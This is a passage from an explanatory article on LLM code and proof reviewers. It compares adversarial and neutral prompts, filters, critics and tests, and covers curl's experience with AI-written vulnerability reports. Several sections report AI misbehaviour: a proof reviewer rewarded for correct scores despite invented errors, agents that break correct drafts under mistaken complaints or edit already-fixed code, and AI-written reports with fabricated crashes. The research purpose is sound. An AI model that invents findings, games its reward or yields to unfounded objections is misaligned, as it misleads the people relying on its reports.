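Suppose one critique has three comments and a reward score of 2.0, and another has five comments and a score of 1.6. With a modifier of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique scores higher, 2.3 to 2.1. With a modifier of 0.3, the longer one does, 3.1 to 2.9. Across the four settings that McAleese and colleagues tried, CriticGPT's average critique grew from two comments to five. The longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more spurious claims. The researchers presented this tradeoff as a curve and said they didn't know which point on it was best for training models.

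The length modifier thus works much like a threshold. Adding a second judge worked better than adjusting the modifier. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and occasionally added others. These teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false claims, a combination that no setting of the modifier could reach. McAleese and colleagues didn't report how many correct comments the contractors deleted, or how many real bugs the search procedure dropped when it chose among critiques.

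### Filters that were measured for what they lose

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage reviewer that ByteDance uses on its own code. One fine-tuned model comments on code changes, following 219 review rules, and another decides whether to keep each comment. On 1,397 test cases, the second stage raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. These rates imply that it removed 103 of the 263 wrong comments and 44 of the 349 correct ones.

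The filter removed far more comments when the first model had been trained without the rules and only 17% of its comments were correct. In that case, it deleted 68% of the wrong comments but also 29% of the correct ones. With Doubao-Pro, the general model from which ByteDance built the system, adding the second stage only raised precision from 7.65% to 7.70% and did not change recall. Doubao-Pro also graded the comments in these tests, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

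In a separate test of 400 comments, Sun and colleagues compared ways of training the filter. The version that gave its verdict before its reasons removed about 80% of the wrong comments, as in the worked example, but it also removed 31% of the correct ones, three times the loss assumed there. A version that reasoned first removed 18% of the correct comments, but its precision was lower (66% compared with 77%) and it took 31 seconds per comment rather than 1.7. ByteDance chose the stricter, faster version because developers who receive many comments tend to ignore them all.

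A more selective filter isn't necessarily better, because it can also discard more real flaws. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models judge 848 cases of possibly vulnerable code. One judge kept 90.5% of the real flaws at a precision of 60.0%. Another, which judged whole functions, kept 63.5% at a precision of 66.5%. For every 100 real flaws, the second judge therefore lost 27 more than the first and let through about 28 fewer false alarms.

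Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, isolated the second model's contribution more cleanly. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 attacked two deliberately vulnerable training applications in 40 runs. Moutesidis independently switched two components on and off: a model that checked each finding against its evidence, and a set of fixed rules for accepting that model's verdicts. Moutesidis fixed the design and the tests before the first run.

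With both the model and the rules on, the system kept 76 of 81 real findings and discarded 22.6% of the false ones. Five of the 19 findings it discarded were real. With only the model on, it kept 98.9% of the real findings and discarded 17.5% of the false ones. The rules alone discarded none of the false ones. Moutesidis aimed to show that the full system keeps at least 90% of real findings, but the test failed because the lower confidence bound was 87.5%. Another Claude model decided which findings were real, and a planned human check was still pending.

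The table compares these filters with the worked example. The last column gives k/m, the factor by which each filter multiplies the ratio of real to false findings.

| Filter | Real findings discarded | False findings removed | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 80% | 4.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, first stage trained on rules | 13% | 39% | 1.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, first stage trained without rules | 29% | 68% | 2.2 |
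| Sun and colleagues, verdict-first filter, separate test | 31% | 80% | 3.4 |
| Moutesidis, model only | 1% | 18% | 1.2 |
| Moutesidis, model and rules | 6% | 23% | 1.2 |

None of these filters matches the example. They also worked on different first-stage outputs, and obvious mistakes are easier to filter out, so the factors can't be used to rank the methods.

Moutesidis also found that a second agent can restore real findings that were wrongly marked as false. A crude pattern-matching rule that was always on had mislabeled five findings this way, and the checking model restored three. The system had no other way to correct the rule's mistakes.

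### A critic for the reviewer

*Adversarial Review*, whose neutral reviewer prompt was described earlier, adds a critic to the usual author and reviewer, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main agent writes the code, the reviewer assesses it, and the critic assesses the review. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds, during which no agent may edit the code. Once they agree, the main agent fixes the reported defects and the process starts again. It ends when the reviewer finds no defects on its first pass and the critic immediately agrees.

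The critic must say whether every issue that the reviewer flagged is a real bug, and whether the reviewer missed any. Looking for missed bugs makes the critic a second reviewer as well as a refuter, so it can add false alarms as well as remove them. Despite the system's name, neither prompt is hostile, and the critic's prompt describes the reviewer as a fellow engineer.

The system was tested on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 100 real code changes from SWE-PRBench. In LiveCodeBench, hidden tests decide whether the final code works. In SWE-PRBench, a model compares the review's comments with those of human reviewers, and the result is scored by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). MARS, one of the systems compared, has three independent reviewers and a fourth agent that weighs their reports.

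| Method | LiveCodeBench, solved | Hard problems solved, of 57 | SWE-PRBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 | – |
| Author criticizes its own code | 77% | 35 | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 36 | 0.495 |
| Two reviewers | 75% | 34 | 0.503 |
| MARS | 82% | 39 | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic, first version | 87% | 43 | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic, revised prompts | – | – | 0.533 |

On LiveCodeBench, the system with a reviewer and critic solved about ten more problems than with a single reviewer, and about five more than MARS. The critic may not account for the whole gain, because the author revised the code only once with a single reviewer but could revise it repeatedly in the full system. The result also measures only the finished code, so it doesn't show how many objections were right.

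On SWE-PRBench, which scores the comments themselves, the first version did worse than a single reviewer. Two cases suggest why. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The critic endorsed them all and added a speculative bug of its own, and the judge classified three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug.

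In both cases the agents reached agreement without enough evidence. The second case is a particular problem for the two-stage design because the exchange of arguments suppressed a correct objection. An agent that sees two reviewers agree may mistake this for independent confirmation when one has persuaded the other.

The original prompts had the critic either agree or disagree with an objection. The revised prompts let it agree, disagree by citing code that contradicts the objection, or call the objection plausible but unproven. In the last case, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug, and could no longer drop the objection just because the critic called it speculative. This raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533, the best result of the five.

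The paper doesn't report precision or recall, so the cause of the gain is unknown. The reported F1 values would result if precision rose from 0.32 to 0.40 with recall fixed at 0.80, or if recall rose from 0.32 to 0.40 with precision fixed at 0.80. The paper also doesn't report how many real objections the critic caused the reviewer to drop under either version. The revised prompts were scored on the same 100 changes that the two cases came from, which probably inflates their scores. Because the judge looks for matches with human comments, a correct objection that no human raised can count against the review.

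In a third test, Claude Code tried to fix 500 real software issues. The first version of the system solved 75.2% of them, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% with no review. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the run without review. In one failure, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The critic didn't dismiss the question as outside the task, and the main agent changed the code to handle it, which broke the solution. A refuter that checks only whether an objection could be true will let through objections that don't matter to the task.

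### Ten reviewers and one test

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, used much more hostile refuters in a month-long search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. The method has several agents hunt for possible defects in different parts of a project. Each candidate then passes through four stages:

- **Stage A:** one agent argues that the defect is real and two try to disprove it. The two attackers see only the claim, not the first agent's argument, so that its reasoning doesn't sway them.
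- **Stage B:** two agents argue for the defect and three against it. Some of them know the earlier discussion and others start fresh.
- **Stage C:** an agent tests the claim by running code where possible, and attackers challenge its stated severity.
- **Stage D:** a model from a different company reviews the claim with minimal background.

The process rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates, or 79%, and validated about 36. In two later projects that used the finished procedure, it rejected 25 of 30 candidates. The search led to four entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and some accepted fixes, so at least some of the validated candidates were real vulnerabilities.

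The figures for each stage are rougher. Agarwal estimates that Stage A rejected 63% of the candidates and Stage B 42% of the rest. Those two rates alone account for about 134 rejections, yet Agarwal also credits Stage D with about five. He alone assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, and he never removed a stage to see what it contributed.

Agarwal did not measure how many real defects the process discarded. If only 5% of the 135 rejected candidates were real, it lost about seven defects. At least one rejection was wrong. All the agents in one round rejected an integer overflow in the image-color library lcms2, because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, assigned to find a smaller trigger, found one of 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw is now one of the four catalogue entries only because a person had overruled the unanimous rejection.

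The opposite mistake happened in an early search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The search involved more than 80 agents, and ten of them, including a senior one acting as arbiter, were assigned to examine a claimed *padding oracle*, a flaw that lets an attacker send altered encrypted messages and learn from the program's responses whether each one decrypted to correctly formatted data. Enough of these responses can reveal a secret. All ten agents confirmed the claim. Agarwal sometimes writes that all 80 or more endorsed it, but the detailed account describes only these ten as assigned to it.

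The flaw did not exist. The agents had assumed that correctly formatted data always yields the real key for the message, so the attacker would see a different result. That is true only of the original message. An altered message with correct formatting yields a wrong key, which fails a later check just as incorrect formatting does. A fresh agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker could not tell them apart. After this failure, Agarwal made an empirical test mandatory.

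According to Agarwal, the agents that endorsed the flaw included dedicated adversarial reviewers. Telling them to disprove the claim didn't help, because they accepted the assumption it rested on. Adding more such agents would have helped little if they shared that assumption. The test succeeded because it didn't depend on anyone spotting the assumption. If the claim had been true, the two responses would have differed, and they didn't.

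One case can't show that hostile wording is useless. In another project, three agents misread the byte order in a specification in the same way, and an adversarial agent caught the error. But that agent was also a stronger model and had not seen the others' discussion, and Agarwal had no neutral refuters for comparison. The evidence for running a test is easier to interpret, because the test settled the OpenSSL claim regardless of the agents' attitude.

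Running code can also mislead. In one project, a test program seemed to confirm a leak in a library, but it had detected its own calculation. A failed attempt to trigger a flaw is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The lcms2 overflow looked harmless until someone found the right input. A refuter should therefore distinguish between failing to reproduce a flaw and showing that the program's result differs from the one the claim predicts.

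### Asking for a quotation, a prediction or a test

Requiring a reviewer to quote the passage it objects to is a weaker demand than requiring a test. It stops the reviewer from inventing text, but as Moutesidis points out, a matching quotation doesn't establish that the conclusion is true. In the spurious objection to `sum_first`, the reviewer could quote `range(n)` exactly and still misstate what that call does.

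A quotation rule can also reject real defects. In one run, the agent had taken over another user's account, but to protect login details, the system had masked the line of the record that identified the user. The checking model could not find the required quotation, so it rejected the finding, one of five real findings that the full system lost. *Adversarial Review* avoids this problem with its third verdict, which returns an objection without a citation to the reviewer for evidence instead of deleting it immediately.

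For ordinary code, the strongest evidence of a bug is usually an input for which the program gives the wrong output. Jin and Chen's filter, built around the reviewer's proposed fix, comes close to providing this evidence. If several rounds of testing are inconclusive, the filter keeps the reviewer's original verdict. After filtering, their five models missed between 1.8% and 6.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs, though the reviewers had already missed some of these before filtering. In Farrag's replication, the filter itself lowered recall by only 0.4 points.

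Those filters could use benchmark tests that defined the correct output. A reviewer of new code may not have such tests because, as Farrag notes, a project's existing tests may not cover the behavior that a change adds. Running the original and the fix will then show that they differ, but not which one is right.

The order in which an agent raises and tests suspicions may also matter. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026), an agent checks each action that would change data, such as sending a payment, before carrying it out. The agent first states what the action should achieve. It then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, each tied to a particular value in its code, and only afterwards looks for evidence. It must mark every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle in advance, and only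 a confirmed one stops the action.

This procedure completed 84.7% of the harder tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone applications. A method that looked for evidence in favor of each action completed 63.5% with the same model. The two methods differ in several ways, so looking for evidence against an action instead of for it may not explain the whole gap. In a narrower comparison, asking how the action could be wrong added 5.6 points when the agent wrote down its suspicions before testing them, but only 0.1 points when it didn't. Oh and colleagues argue that an agent that raises and tests concerns at the same time tends to choose ones it expects to resolve easily.

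This is some of the best evidence that an adversarial question can help, but only as part of a procedure that forces the agent to test specific claims. The success rates don't measure how many correct suspicions the agent dismissed.

### Checking the objections to a proof

Nobody can run a proof written in ordinary prose, so a refuter has to rely on judgment. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues built such a refuter because their training method had given a proof reviewer a reason to invent errors. Mathematicians had scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The reviewer wrote an analysis and then predicted the score. If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ the prediction, the reward for a correctly formatted answer was

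1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because step 7 is false. A reviewer that gives it 0 because of an imaginary error in step 3 still earns the full reward of 1. The training therefore rewarded correct verdicts regardless of the reasons given for them. Tests that check only a reviewer's verdict have the same weakness, but here it also affected what the model learned.

Shao and colleagues added *meta-verification*, in which a second model checks whether each reported error exists and whether the errors justify the score. They trained this model on reviews that mathematicians had graded. A review gets 0 if all its objections are unreasonable, 0.5 if only some are, and up to 1 if all are sound. They multiplied the reviewer's reward by this grade, so the review that wrongly blames step 3 earns nothing, even though its score for the proof is right.

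After training with the new reward, the average grade of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. The reviewer apparently learned to give better reasons without becoming more lenient or more severe. But the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and graded the reviews, so some of the gain could come from learning to write what the meta-verifier grades highly. The paper gives no independent count of invented errors before and after training.

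Meta-verification also checks only for false objections. Under its instructions, a review that finds no errors counts as reasonable in its analysis of errors, even if the proof is obviously wrong. This does little harm during training, because a reviewer that gives a perfect score to a worthless proof still earns 0 from the first part of the reward. Used alone as a filter, however, the meta-verifier could not recover missed errors. Shao and colleagues did not report how many real errors it wrongly dismissed.

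Such dismissals matter because the researchers later used the system to label new proofs automatically. The reviewer analyzed each proof several times, and a reported error counted only if a majority of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. If no error was confirmed this way, the system labeled the proof correct. If the meta-verifier dismissed a real error, a flawed proof could therefore be used in training as a correct one. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no error rate.

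## Choosing a setting and testing it on your own work

A lower criterion can be the right choice even if the reviewer's judgment stays the same, provided that a missed defect is expensive enough. Let ΔR be the rise in recall when the instruction changes from neutral to adversarial, ΔF the rise in the false-positive rate, and π the base rate. V is the value of catching one defect and K is the cost of one false alarm, in the same units. The change pays when

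ΔR·π·V > ΔF·(1 − π)·K

In the 200-function test, recall rose from 0.70 to 0.85 and the false-positive rate from 0.20 to 0.37, so ΔR is 0.15 and ΔF is 0.17. The table applies these figures to 1,000 functions at three base rates.

| Base rate | Extra defects caught | Extra false alarms | Precision, neutral to adversarial | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 168 | 3% to 2% | 112K |
| 10% | 15 | 153 | 28% to 20% | 10K |
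| 50% | 75 | 85 | 78% to 70% | 1.1K |

Suppose a false alarm wastes half an hour. At a base rate of 10%, the adversarial instruction is worth using only if catching a bug at this stage rather than later saves more than about five hours. This saving, V, is small if the test suite would catch the same bug an hour later.

At a 10% base rate, the neutral instruction catches 70 defects and raises 180 false alarms, so it is worth using only if V exceeds about 2.6K. Adding the refuter from the earlier example changes the comparison considerably. With its assumed error rates, switching to the adversarial instruction is worthwhile once V exceeds about 2.3K.

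With equal-width curves, the best criterion for given costs is

c = ln[(1 − π)K / (πV)] / d′

For a d′ of 1.37, a base rate of 10% and V = 10K, this gives a best criterion of −0.08. The two reviewers are nearly tied because that is about midway between the neutral reviewer's 0.16 and the adversarial reviewer's −0.35. If V is 50K, the best criterion is −1.25. The reviewer would then catch 97% of the defective functions but also flag 71% of the sound ones, so someone might as well read them all.

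The inequality treats K as fixed, but a developer who receives too many false alarms may stop reading. According to *CR-Bench-v2*, engineers who use review agents on live repositories report that noisy comments hamper productivity and slow adoption. In the example, a developer who skips more than 18% of the adversarial reviewer's flags at random because of the extra false alarms sees fewer real defects than with the neutral reviewer.

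### What reports cost the curl project

K often falls on someone other than the person who chooses the instruction. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet, paid for vulnerability reports through HackerOne from April 2019 until January 31, 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the project's announcement, describes ending the payments as an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting".

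In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, shows an AI-written report whose function, crash and debugger session were all invented. He describes the burnout of replying "This isn't real" many times a day. According to Agarwal, below 5% of reports before the closure were confirmed, or at least 19 unconfirmed reports for each confirmed one. A reporter could generate an AI-written report in minutes and lose nothing if it was wrong.

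The curl project returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026). By October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The maintainers had instead received hundreds of reports within a few months, all prepared with some help from AI and most accurate. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

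Accurate reports can also overwhelm their readers. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes all of curl's key maintainers as strained and overloaded. From October 26, the project required reporters to file low- and medium-severity reports publicly so others could help assess them. Google paused payments for reports on open-source software because its staff couldn't keep up with automated submissions, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026).

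One batch of reports shows how much measured precision depends on what counts as a defect. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the curl project 45 reports of security vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts on them.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

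Precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug does. The maintainers had recently tightened their criteria for a low-severity vulnerability, which lowers the first figure. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks the scanner classifies bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. His account doesn't cover the scanner's instructions, so it can't show whether adversarial wording contributed to this.

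The report that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. A maintainer noticed, but an agent that applies patches automatically might not have.

### Agents that "repair" sound work

Many systems pass a reviewer's objections straight to the agent that wrote the work. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) measured what happens when the objections are wrong. Five Gemini models each received 20 completed reports or calculations, with one complaint per draft. Fifteen of the complaints were mistaken objections to correct drafts, and the other five identified real flaws.

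The models broke 41 of the 75 correct drafts (55%) and repaired 24 of the 25 flawed ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke all 15 of its correct drafts, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 4, and Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest of the five, broke none.

Suppose an agent with the pooled rates handles the extra flags from the adversarial instruction at a 10% base rate. It repairs about 14 of the 15 extra defects and breaks about 84 of the 153 sound functions flagged. If a new defect is as bad as an old one, switching to the adversarial instruction helps only when more than about 39% of the functions are defective. These figures are only illustrative, because Bui's models revised reports and calculations rather than short functions.

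Bui's remedy is to have the agent write down its main claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the complaint, and then to follow a rule: keep what it has verified, check specific objections, and ask for a failing case when the complaint is vague. When the models wrote this record first, they broke 9 of the 75 correct drafts and still repaired 23 of the 25 flawed ones. When they wrote it after reading the complaint, they broke 34 of the correct drafts. At the lower rates achieved by writing the record first, the adversarial switch in the example would be worthwhile at a base rate of about 13% or more.

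Telling the author to stand firm works less well. On a set of exam questions with 238 valid and 238 mistaken hints, stronger instructions not to change their answers made the models reject more of both, which is a criterion shift on the author's side. Bui tested only Gemini models, and the mistaken complaints were usually brief objections with no failing case. A hostile reviewer's detailed objection might be more persuasive, but it also gives the author something to check.

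Coding agents also edit correct code without being pressed to. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents changed the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports 60% to 90% in a similar test with 50 runs per model. Both papers count any unnecessary edit, whether or not it broke anything.

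Gloaguen and colleagues then told the agents to reproduce the bug first, then fix it or leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of unnecessary edits fell from 35% to 19.5%. But on 150 tasks where an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug, it also edited the code less often, down from 29% to 19%. Under both instructions, it was slightly less likely to edit the broken code than the correct code. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug, without mentioning that they could leave the code alone, didn't help.

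The author's reaction also depends on how the objection is phrased. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed challenges to eleven leading models about 760,000 times, comparing each with a control without the challenge. Some challenges asserted the opposite answer, while others only questioned the model's answer. A model's tendency to give in to one kind barely predicted its tendency to give in to the other. Anyone who connects a reviewer to an authoring agent should therefore test the agent with objections the reviewer actually produces, including spurious ones.

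### A test in seven steps

A team can test an adversarial instruction on its own material as follows.

1. Collect pairs of a defective item and its corrected version. The project's history is a good source, because it contains bugs that earlier reviewers missed. Keep some pairs out of sight while adjusting the wording, and use only those for the final comparison. With 100 pairs and fresh items for each instruction, a difference in d′ has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, and halving that figure takes four times as many pairs. Giving both instructions the same items usually makes the comparison more precise.

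2. Write a neutral control of the same length and with the same output format. Both prompts should name the same types of error, ask for reasons before the verdict, require the same evidence and allow the answer "no defect found". Only the opening should differ. The neutral one could be "You are reviewing a function. It may be correct or defective, and either answer is acceptable." The adversarial one could be "You are a hostile reviewer. Treat the function as broken until you fail to break it." Each has 16 words. This pair changes both the tone and the default verdict, so separating those two effects would take a third prompt.

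3. Run each instruction on every item at least three times, because a model's verdict can change between identical calls. To get a confidence interval, draw pairs at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recalculate the difference between the instructions, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw should keep all the runs on a pair together, since they aren't independent.

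4. Match the objections to the known defects, and count a detection only if an objection names the right one. The person or model that does the matching shouldn't know which instruction produced the review.

5. Audit the apparent false alarms from both instructions, along with a sample of the supposedly sound items that neither flagged.

6. Calculate d′ and c for each instruction. If d′ is similar and c has fallen, the adversarial instruction has probably just made the reviewer stricter. Then put the measured rates into the cost inequality. The base rate should come from the team's real work, not from the test, in which half the items are defective. If reviews contain several objections, compare the extra grounded objections with the extra spurious and immaterial ones instead.

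7. Compare the adversarial reviewer with a neutral one that costs the same in total. If an adversarial review costs twice as much because the model writes more, the fair comparison is with two neutral reviews.

Comparing the adversarial reviewer with two neutral reviews could easily change the decision. If the two neutral reviews were independent and a flag from either one counted, recall would be 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and the false-positive rate 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Both are better than the adversarial reviewer's 0.85 and 0.37. But repeated runs of one model share many of their mistakes, so the real figures will fall between these and a single neutral review's recall of 0.70 and false-positive rate of 0.20.

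The prompts in *CR-Bench-v2* show how the control in step 2 can go wrong. The benchmark compares a single-pass reviewer with one that looks again for missed bugs. The single-pass prompt asks for potential bugs, while the other reviewer's first prompt asks for only the issues it is confident are real. If the second reviewer's comments are more useful, the extra passes may not be the reason.

### When the labels are wrong

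The audit can reverse the result of the test. Suppose that in the 200-function example, the adversarial reviewer's 37 false alarms include all 20 of the neutral reviewer's. An audit then finds that 10 of the 37 functions have a real, unrecorded bug. The neutral reviewer had flagged 4 of those 10. After the audit, there are 110 defective functions and 90 sound ones.

| Labels | Neutral: recall / false positives | d′ | Adversarial: recall / false positives | d′ |
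|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 / 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.85 / 0.37 | 1.37 |
| After auditing the flagged functions | 0.67 / 0.18 | 1.37 | 0.86 / 0.30 | 1.62 |
| After auditing every function | 0.64 / 0.19 | 1.25 | 0.83 / 0.32 | 1.41 |

The adversarial instruction now seems to improve judgment, but auditing only the flagged functions favors the reviewer that flags more, because defective functions that both reviewers missed still count as sound. The last row assumes that 5 of the 63 functions that neither reviewer flagged were also defective, which shrinks the gain from 0.25 to 0.16. Step 5 therefore includes items that neither instruction flagged.

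In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found an extreme case of mislabeled false alarms. They tested systems that answer questions from supplied passages. A model changed one fact throughout the passages, other models answered from the altered text, and three judges compared each answer with the original passages. The judges had to flag any factual error, but the labels recorded only whether an answer had repeated the planted one, so correctly flagging a different error could count as a false alarm.

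By those labels, the judges raised 209 false alarms in 1,087 verdicts on answers without the planted error, or 19%. A reviewer examined 25 of the 209 and found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. In one of the 22, the answer avoided the planted error but credited the US securities regulator with an accounting rule that the passages attributed to another body.

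When none of n cases has a property, the upper 95% limit on its true share is about 3/n, which is 12% for the 25 cases here. But those cases were not a random sample, and only one person judged them. Most of the apparent false alarms involved answers that refused the question or reported conflicting evidence, so a similar audit of code reviews could give quite different results. The same audit found no missed errors in 31 answers that were labeled sound and that the judges had also accepted.

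Labels for free-text comments also depend on the scorer's instructions. *CR-Bench-v2* scored the same set of GPT-5.2's review comments with three judge models, each using a balanced, a strict and a lenient prompt. The table shows the share of comments that each judge labeled useful.

| Judge | Balanced | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 94% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 38% | 44% |
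| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78% | 41% | 15% |

The share of comments judged useful ranges from 15% to 99% for the same set of comments. The "lenient" prompt gave the lowest share for two of the three judges, possibly because it doesn't define its categories, whereas the balanced prompt tells the judge to treat a comment as valid unless it is really unhelpful. The share of known defects found varied less, from 22% to 31%, because the judge had a description of the defect to compare with each comment.

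Comparisons made with the same judge and prompt were more reliable than the absolute figures. In all nine combinations, the reviewer that looked again for missed bugs scored higher on both measures. But in the first version of the benchmark, looking again had lowered the share of GPT-5.2's comments that were useful.

Human labels aren't fully reliable either. When three experienced developers sorted 60 comments into hits on the known bug, valid suggestions and noise, pairs of them agreed on only 48% to 75% of the comments. A team that runs its own test should have two people label some of the same comments, and distrust any difference between instructions that depends on whose labels the team uses.

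### Stating the base rate instead

A hostile persona is an indirect way to tell the reviewer that defects are common. A prompt could instead state the expected rate, as in "About one in ten of these functions has a bug." That avoids telling the reviewer "This function has a bug" when most of the functions don't have one.

An ideal reviewer would convert this rate to odds and multiply them by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the evidence is four times as likely in a function with a bug as in one without. If half of all functions are defective, the odds of a bug are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If only one in ten is defective, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the evidence raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

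Language models don't make this adjustment accurately. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked small open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and stated a base rate in the prompt. He compared six base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. The base models' answers shifted by less than the stated change in odds, while most of the assistant versions' answers shifted by more. The models people use as reviewers are assistant versions, so a reviewer told that one function in ten is defective might act as if bugs were even rarer, and miss more of them.

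Judging authorship is a different task from finding bugs, and these models were bad at it. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. The closest evidence from actual reviewing is Mazaheri and Mazaheri's leniency sentence, which combined a claim that subtle errors are rare with a warning about wrong reports. Its effect varied widely between models.

It is therefore worth testing a third instruction that states the base rate, alongside the neutral and adversarial ones. If the reviewer sees one item at a time, half the test set can be defective even when the prompt says one in ten, because recall is calculated only from the defective items and the false-positive rate only from the sound ones. If stating the true rate makes the model flag too few items, a higher stated rate may give a better balance between defects found and false alarms, but the number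 is then just another way to adjust how readily the model flags an item.
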